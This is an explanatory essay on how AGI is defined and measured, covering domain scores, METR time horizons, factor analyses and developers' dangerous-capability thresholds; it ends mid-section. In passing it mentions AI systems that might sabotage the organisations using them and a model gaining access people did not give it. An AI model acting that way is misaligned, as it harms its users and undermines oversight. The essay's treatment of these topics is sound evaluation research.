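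The ten domains have an advantage over a definition a company writes for itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the domains come from a theory psychologists had already developed, so a developer can't pass by choosing the ones its model is good at. But the paper observes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. A system could therefore score 100% even if it can't pursue a goal by itself, which weakens the link between this kind of AGI and loss of control.

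The total score is harder to defend than the domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights turn intelligence into a "flat checklist", and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Definition of AGI* also says that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the whole profile. However, its abstract gives the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 without their domain scores.

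Other ways of combining the scores would give very different totals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as an arithmetic mean, which lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. If testers multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero.

*A Definition of AGI* also comes closer to the single-scale view than its ten domains suggest. It compares overall intelligence to the "horsepower" of an engine, an analogy from the psychologist Arthur Jensen's work on g, the general factor of intelligence. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, the theory behind the domains puts g at the top, above the broad abilities. Ethics scholars who object to g therefore have a reason to object to the total score too, though this doesn't make the domain scores wrong.

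In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose profiling an AI system across ten faculties. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would say that a system below the median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", however well it does on the other nine. But they say that good tests are still missing for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition.

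### Two systems with the same total

Suppose testers score two systems, Locksmith and Usher, on the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*. The table groups the domains for simplicity.

| Domains | Maximum | Locksmith | Usher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Vision, hearing, speed | 30 | 2 | 28 |
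| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Locksmith can read the software that controls a power grid, find a flaw in it and write a program that exploits the flaw. Usher recognises faces and voices almost instantly and can direct people around a busy station, but it can barely read. Someone who wants to protect the grid should worry about Locksmith and not Usher, but both have the same total of 50.

The tie also depends on the weights. If vision, hearing and speed were worth half of the marks, and the other two groups a quarter each, Usher would lead by about 64 to 36. More weight on reasoning would put Locksmith ahead. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem with its choice of programming language. No experiment can settle the weights, because they reflect what somebody considers important.

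The profile is much more informative, since it shows that Locksmith is good at the things a hacker needs, but it doesn't settle whether Locksmith is dangerous. Another system could have the same ten scores but know nothing about computer networks, because the domains deliberately leave out specialised know-how. The scores also don't show what Locksmith tends to do, since Burnell and colleagues' framework leaves such "propensities" for other research. To find out whether Locksmith threatens the grid, testers would have to give it something like the grid's software and see what happens.

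*A Definition of AGI* seems to accept this. It defines several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore kept task-based thresholds alongside their general concept and used the thresholds to identify the dangers.

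A profile answers part of the ethics critique. It makes AGI less vague, gives testers something to test, and doesn't require anyone to rank Locksmith against Usher. But someone still has to choose the domains, and *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Choosing which danger to focus on is also a value judgment. A civil liberties lawyer might worry far more about Usher, which could follow every passenger in the station, than about Locksmith. Burnell and colleagues add that anyone deploying AI for a particular purpose must also test it for that purpose, which is part of what Gebru and Torres asked for.

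Adding up the domain scores produces a single number again, and that number depends on how the domains are weighted unless the total is 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. "This system has reached AGI" can therefore be a meaningful claim under this definition, but "this system is 57% of the way to AGI" depends on a choice of weights that the paper proposing the definition calls one of many possible. The ethics scholars' objection to a single scale applies mainly to claims about how close AI is to AGI.

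### Keeping "superintelligence"

Several people who reject "AGI" still use "superintelligence", including Hendrycks and his co-authors in *Superintelligence Strategy* and Toner, who prefers the term for now because superintelligence is further away. The word doesn't have to assume a single scale. A system that scored 95% in every domain would be ahead of both Locksmith and Usher however the domains were weighted, so people could agree that it was better without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. Calling an AI superintelligent is the same sort of comparison if the word means that the AI far exceeds people at *every* cognitive task. Carlsmith's comparison of a mansion and a shack is another example.

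People return to the single scale when they describe the route from AGI to superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, place human-level AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on one continuum based on the Legg–Hutter score. They say that their use of the score is "not literal" and that real systems may have jagged abilities, but also that the continuum means they don't need to define precisely where AGI and superintelligence begin. That reasoning depends on the single scale, and if Locksmith and Usher improve in different ways, there may be no fact about which of them is further along.

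Genewein and colleagues set a threshold for superintelligence high enough to avoid most borderline cases. They suggest a system that, on virtually any task, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does the work perhaps ten times faster. But a much less capable system could already help someone attack a power grid or start a pandemic, so this threshold is a poor early warning of such dangers.

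They also concede that a system that matches a human expert on a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. As AI approaches that level, people will probably disagree about "superintelligence" for the same reasons they disagree about "AGI". Musk had already declared the arrival of superintelligence by November 2026, so Toner's reason for preferring the word may not last long.

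## Are task time horizons a new single scale of intelligence?

The total score in *A Definition of AGI* depends on how much weight each domain gets. Time horizons seem to avoid that choice by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's graph of time horizons, one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress, puts every model on one line, from a few seconds up to many hours. That looks a lot like the single scale that ethics scholars object to. METR does rank models by one number, but that number describes performance on a particular set of mostly software tasks and can be a very poor guide to other work.

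### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which METR estimates in four steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark automatically. They range from looking up a fact to training a machine learning system.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed.
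3. It runs each model several times on each task and records the successes and failures.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR averages the human times with the geometric mean, so one very slow person has less influence. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people usually make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure instead. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made about eight attempts per task in the original study, and METR now launches six.

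The curve comes from logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The fraction p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A more capable model has a higher α. β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount as going from one hour to two.

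A 12-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though it is often misread as meaning that a model works alone for 12 hours. According to METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time at some of them and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again often doesn't help, because failures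 depend mostly on which tasks a model can do rather than on luck.

Another problem is that the people METR timed didn't know the projects they were working on, though they had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors and thinks that someone doing equivalent work in their normal job would be quicker. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample was also very small and biased towards METR's peers.

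If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical experts at every task, every measured horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would stay the same. A rule meant for models with a horizon of eight hours would then apply to models whose real horizon was four. If the contractors were slow only at the long tasks, the growth rate would be wrong too.

### What one curve implies

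A model's time horizon can depend heavily on the success rate used to define it. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Assuming that both points lie on one logistic curve, they are enough to work out its slope. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, so

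$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4 - \ln 1}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx \frac{1.39}{3.42} \approx 0.41$$

With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. Opus 4.5 would have odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance, on a task of 9 hours 38 minutes, which is twice 289 minutes. A 40-hour task is just over three doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the odds would be about 0.29 to 1, or a 22% chance.

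That last figure comes from extending the curve well past the evidence, since even METR's larger 2026 suite has no task longer than about 30 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considered a different model, in which an AI has a constant chance of going wrong for every minute that a person would need for the task. On this assumption, Opus 4.5's chance of success would halve with each additional 289 minutes of task length, and it would complete a 40-hour task about once in 300 attempts rather than about once in five.

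We can't use METR's 27-minute figure for the 80% horizon to decide which curve is right. Ord's model predicts 93 minutes, but METR didn't measure the 27 minutes separately. It read both the 50% and 80% horizons off its fitted logistic curve, so both already assume that curve's shape. Setting a threshold for week-long projects therefore requires tests on week-long projects.

Even for tasks of familiar length, a threshold has to state a success rate. Opus 4.5 would meet a four-hour threshold at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it would fall short by a factor of almost nine. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI all along. If the logistic curve held, the 95% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be just under two minutes.

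METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the marking rejected correct answers on two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

Whether a 50% success rate is too low depends on the harm. A bank that lets AI make payments needs nearly all of them to be right, but a criminal who attacks a hundred companies may be satisfied with breaking into 20.

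### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. The first three figures in this table come from that release, and METR added the other two models later.

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
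|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The same models have different horizons on the two suites. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, and GPT-5's rose from about 137 minutes to 214. A three-hour threshold would have excluded GPT-5 in 2025 and included it in 2026, although the model had not changed. METR found that most new estimates lay within the margins of error of the old ones, but a rule based on a single length of time doesn't allow for that error unless its drafters add a margin.

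Estimates of the growth rate vary as well. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on the new suite and 109 days on the old one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

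These differences grow quickly when people extend the trend. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours, or one working week, if it doubled every seven months, and to about 206 hours, more than five working weeks, if it doubled every 89 days. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding often depend on which rate the forecaster chooses.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake it had found in its own analysis, which lowered some recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The mistake was in the regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. A 20% reduction equals about a month of progress at the fastest doubling rate. That is small compared with the thousandfold or greater rise in horizons since 2019, but large enough to change whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

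Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's time horizon estimates but don't dispute the exponential trend. They point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, so exponential growth isn't built into the method.

### The top of the suite

METR's method needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ended. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

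In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the long ones are more often guesses. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, even though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Her reaction is reasonable, because a noisy measurement can still show that a forecast was too low.

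METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite "nearly saturated" weeks after its release. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Marcus thought the alarm about Mythos was misplaced, because there was still plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success. He is right about the 80% level. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos's horizon at that level was only about four hours. METR has many more tasks of about that length. But this is little help to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do a month-long project at all, because METR's suite doesn't contain one.

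METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. In the full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it thinks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

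Longer tasks postpone the problem, but they are expensive to build. Timing four people on a month-long task takes four months of skilled work, and anyone who gives up provides no completion time. METR can use experts' estimates of how long the work takes instead, but the measurement would then depend on opinion, even though it was supposed to replace opinions about how advanced AI is.

### An ability score in minutes

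METR's formula gives each task a single difficulty and, when every model has the same slope, each model a single ability. Nguyen and Fithian explain that this is a form of item response theory, a statistical method examiners use to score pupils and exam questions together. A pupil who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher ability score, and a question that able pupils get wrong gets a higher difficulty score.

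METR adds a link between the scale and something outside the test, the time humans take to do the tasks. Ability scores from an exam have no natural unit, so it is hard to say what a gain of three points means, but anyone can understand a score expressed in human time. Nguyen and Fithian compare this with the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading. A Lexile score ranks children by how well they read, but few teachers would treat it as a ranking of their intelligence.

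Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks to check whether human time tracks difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that it was close to METR's assumption for most task lengths. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, tasks that take a person longer were hardly any harder for an AI.

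The flat stretch means that equal distances on METR's graph don't represent equal gains. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship could also be flat or unusually steep for tasks longer than a day, for which nobody has enough data. A jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon might then reflect a small or an enormous improvement.

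Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). They matched METR's figures more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's graph may measure a general ability at METR's tasks rather than a length of time, and the label in hours may be its least reliable part.

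This is the best argument for calling time horizons a single scale. But the method assumes that one number per model is enough, and a good fit on software tasks can't show that the same number would work elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian raise this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to. For their analysis, they assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that one ability score is adequate, so they can study how difficulty relates to time.

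Still, METR's scale is meant to cover much less than Legg and Hutter's, which was supposed to cover every environment that a program can describe. Anyone can look at the kinds of tasks METR uses and object that they are the wrong ones.

### Horizons on other kinds of work

Ord describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks. He also notes that some simple spatial reasoning tasks are hard for AI, while some tasks that would take a person extremely long are quick for it. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes, but it has been trivial for computers for decades. Human time is a useful common measure only if the relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI is roughly stable across tasks.

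Task time horizons aren't stable across fields. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In that July 2025 work, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. With a gap of that size, a model with a two-hour horizon for programming would have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through websites.

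Time horizons are a poor measure of how good models are at some kinds of work. On questions about videos, METR found only a weak relationship between how long people took and whether AI succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues, who studied thousands of ordinary work tasks, also found that human time predicted AI success poorly. Where longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, the curve relating success to task length is nearly flat, and small changes in the data can move its 50% crossing point by hours.

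Even software work outside METR's suite differs from the tasks in it. Witkin lists ways in which those tasks are unrealistic, most of which METR had pointed out itself. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely short, and a single mistake seldom ruins everything, whereas an engineer who deletes a company's customer records usually can't start again. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

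OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents in its own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two October rates, with each placed at the middle of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two points, but it is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had found for Mythos months earlier.

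The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some of this variation may come from differences in task length. Even so, a single time horizon for "AI research" would hide which parts of the work agents can do.

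Naam, a technology writer, compares OpenAI's data and similar data from Google with benchmark predictions. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, which would otherwise make the agents look worse than they are. He calculates that predictions based on METR's trend are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

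| Tasks | Success rate | Length in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | at least 16 hours |
| METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | about 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research, October 2026 | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research (Naam's estimate) | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Google's internal work (Naam's estimate) | 80% | 9 minutes |

Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. A researcher who knows OpenAI's code may finish in 30 minutes what would take METR's contractors several hours, and Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave his predictions three or four times too long. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep back the ones they expect it to fail or hand over the ones they couldn't do themselves. Company data describes real work better than METR's suite does,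 but it is therefore harder to compare across companies or years.

METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

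Time horizons can still inform arguments about risk. A cyberattack is software work, and some attacks have an automatic test of success, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so its results are more relevant to the danger of cyberattacks than to mass unemployment. They provide very little evidence about whether a model could help someone grow a virus or persuade a crowd.

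### Whether abilities rise together

A software horizon would be more informative about other dangers if AI's abilities tended to improve together. Researchers have studied whether they do, using factor analysis and similar methods. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then look for the single combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

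That combination usually accounts for most of the variance. In 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and a smaller set of 88, and found that one factor explained about 85% of the variance. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one factor explained about 80% in the models they studied. Richard Ren and co-authors got about 75% the same year, when they checked whether supposed tests of AI safety were measuring general capability. *A Definition of AGI* cites the last two studies.

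In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later worked on Google DeepMind's ten-faculty proposal, and several colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic" and that three factors described them better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This doesn't directly contradict the other findings, because one factor can explain most of the variation while two more explain a useful part of the rest.

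The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same sort of statistics as METR's time horizons to combine many benchmarks into one score. Models have been tested on different sets of benchmarks, but the overlap between the sets lets Epoch AI put all the models on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian write that the index can cover more kinds of tests than METR's method because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, but that a point on it has no obvious meaning.

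Naam calls the index a "general 'IQ' score". He reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a 15-point rise would predict a horizon eight times as long. This suggests that software ability and broader test scores have risen together. But newer models are better at almost everything, and any two measurements that rise steadily over the same years will be correlated.

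The two scales can also give different sizes for the same advance. METR's estimate for Mythos caused something close to panic, while Marcus pointed to a graph in which the same model was not far from the existing trend on Epoch's index. Both scales put Mythos ahead of earlier models, but they differed on how far ahead, which people need to know to judge whether progress is speeding up.

This difficulty affects claims about Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Progress nearly doubled in speed only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down. METR spent several weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic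 in October 2026*, published in November 2026. The assessment was cautious about the evidence, and Infobae notes METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real gain.

### Why a common factor isn't a single ability

Towns with more dentists also tend to have more bakeries, traffic lights and primary schools. A statistician who analysed a few hundred towns would find one strong factor, mostly population, that predicted the number of bakeries quite well. But nobody would conclude that dentists and bakeries share an inner cause, and a town could lose every baker without losing a dentist.

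Language models differ in size in much the same way. Developers train some with thousands of times as much computing power as others, on much more text, and the larger ones usually do better on every test. The common factor may largely reflect how much developers spent on each model. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of a few originals, so Ilić's sample of 1,232 models provides much less evidence than 1,232 independent models would.

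Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If three models score 20, 50 and 80 on coding, 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics, and all score 0 on remembering yesterday's conversation, one factor explains all the variation between them, even though none of them can remember anything. *A Definition of AGI* reports similar real scores, with both GPT-4 and GPT-5 getting zero for long-term memory storage. Models' scores can therefore share a strong common factor even when their abilities are extremely jagged compared with people's.

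Most of these analyses use written tests with definite answers. The first factor might explain much less of the variation in scores if the tests also covered video, robotics and the design of useful experiments.

Even so, a common factor helps people who want to keep a general concept. They can treat a jump in the overall score as a warning, whether it comes from a single ability or a large budget.

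People who would rather name separate dangers can also use the correlation to plan tests in one field from results in another, but their argument doesn't depend on it because they treat each danger separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on it even less, because a model that improved at everything at once would still have only the access that people gave it or that it managed to take.

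A strong common factor weakens ethics scholars' case against a single scale of intelligence but doesn't refute it. They can no longer say that ranking today's language models by one number is meaningless, because the number predicts a good deal about how a model will do on a new written test. But the ranking still doesn't extend to people, they can argue, because people's strengths have a different pattern, and someone still had to choose which tests to include.

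The correlation may weaken. Developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for each success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction. If developers keep training this way, software horizons could double several more times while judgment improves slowly. A developer could also train a modest model intensively in one dangerous field. This might barely change the model's overall score, so only a test in that field would show the improvement.

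## Dangerous-capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI companies already test models for particular dangers, regardless of the models' overall scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set dangerous-capability thresholds in a published safety framework. Companies have restricted several models under these frameworks without deciding whether any of them was AGI. But the companies themselves write the thresholds, judge whether a model has reached them, and can revise them.

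### How a threshold works

Developers base a dangerous-capability threshold on a threat model, which describes how people could come to harm. Suppose a biology graduate wants to release a known pathogen. They have to obtain it, grow it and spread it without being arrested first. The developer asks which step stops most such people today, and whether an AI model could get them past it. For biological weapons, the obstacle is often practical know-how that experts learn in a laboratory and rarely write down.

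The developer then decides how much help at that step would be too much. It can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so it relies on substitutes, such as questions about why an experiment failed. These tests should be easier than the real task, so that a model passes them some time before it becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set this safety margin at a factor of six in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far short of dangerous capabilities. The company retested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so at least one round of testing would fall between the warning level and the danger.

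*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the last part, the response, as an "if-then" pair: if a model reaches a certain ability, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. A developer that can't make its safeguards strong enough should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide how to train and release them. Their examples included cyberattack, persuasion and help with weapons. Anthropic's policy added promises tied to AI Safety Levels, which are modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in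 place before its models reached the next level.

OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which they would treat a risk as intolerable.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A company could base that threshold on a model's ability, the probability of harm, or the computing power used to train the model. The table applies each approach to the same danger, a cyberattack on hospitals.

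| Kind of threshold | Example | What someone must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer used more than a stated amount of computing power in training | The developer's records |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software without help | The results of tests |
| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of an attack that closes 50 hospitals by more than one percentage point | How many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how well safeguards work |

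*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that regulators commonly use compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. Compute is easy to check but reveals little about what a model can do. The paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

The gap between capability and risk can be large. If *n* groups attempt the hospital attack each year and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

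$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The same model can add different amounts of risk, depending on how many groups try and how many of them can use it. If 200 groups try in a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is about 2%. A model that raises each group's chance to 1 in 2,000 raises the yearly risk to about 9.5%, well over the limit in the table. If only 20 groups try, the same model raises the risk from 0.2% to 1%, which is within the limit. If 200 groups try but safeguards keep nine in ten of them from using the model, the risk rises only from 2% to about 2.8%.

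Leonie Koessler and co-authors argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly define how much danger is too much. But risk is hard to estimate, partly because nobody knows how many groups would try to cause harm. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. Koessler and co-authors therefore recommended that, for now, companies use a risk threshold to choose their capability thresholds and then base most decisions on capability. Companies have mostly not set a risk threshold. When Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

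### What the current thresholds require

OpenAI sets two capability levels, "High" for abilities that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" for those that could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic calls its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

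The table paraphrases OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target |
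| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons with catastrophic potential | No threshold |
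| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. Anthropic gives more detail about the people involved. For CB-2, it imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. The weapon's potential consequences would have to be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

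These definitions also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing CB-2 help with help from the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline year captures gains that build up over several releases. If each new model made a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, no single release would look like a large step, but the novice's chances would more than double after four releases (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

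The most surprising difference is in cybersecurity. A model with Astra's abilities counts as Critical under OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic's policy sets no level of hacking ability at which the company must restrict a model, though it can still choose to.

Anthropic's other thresholds concern automated research and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them. The sabotage threshold depends on a system's abilities, how much people rely on it and how much access they have given it, so it partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people confuse what AI can do with the power it has.

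None of the three companies uses AGI as a trigger. OpenAI's framework opens with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but organises the work by area of danger. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) mentions, as background to the policy, that the company was becoming more careful as its systems got "closer to AGI".

OpenAI may soon change its thresholds. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation in May, when it published a separate document about its legal duties. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's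 risks. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November, so the 2025 wording still applies.

### Models that reached a threshold

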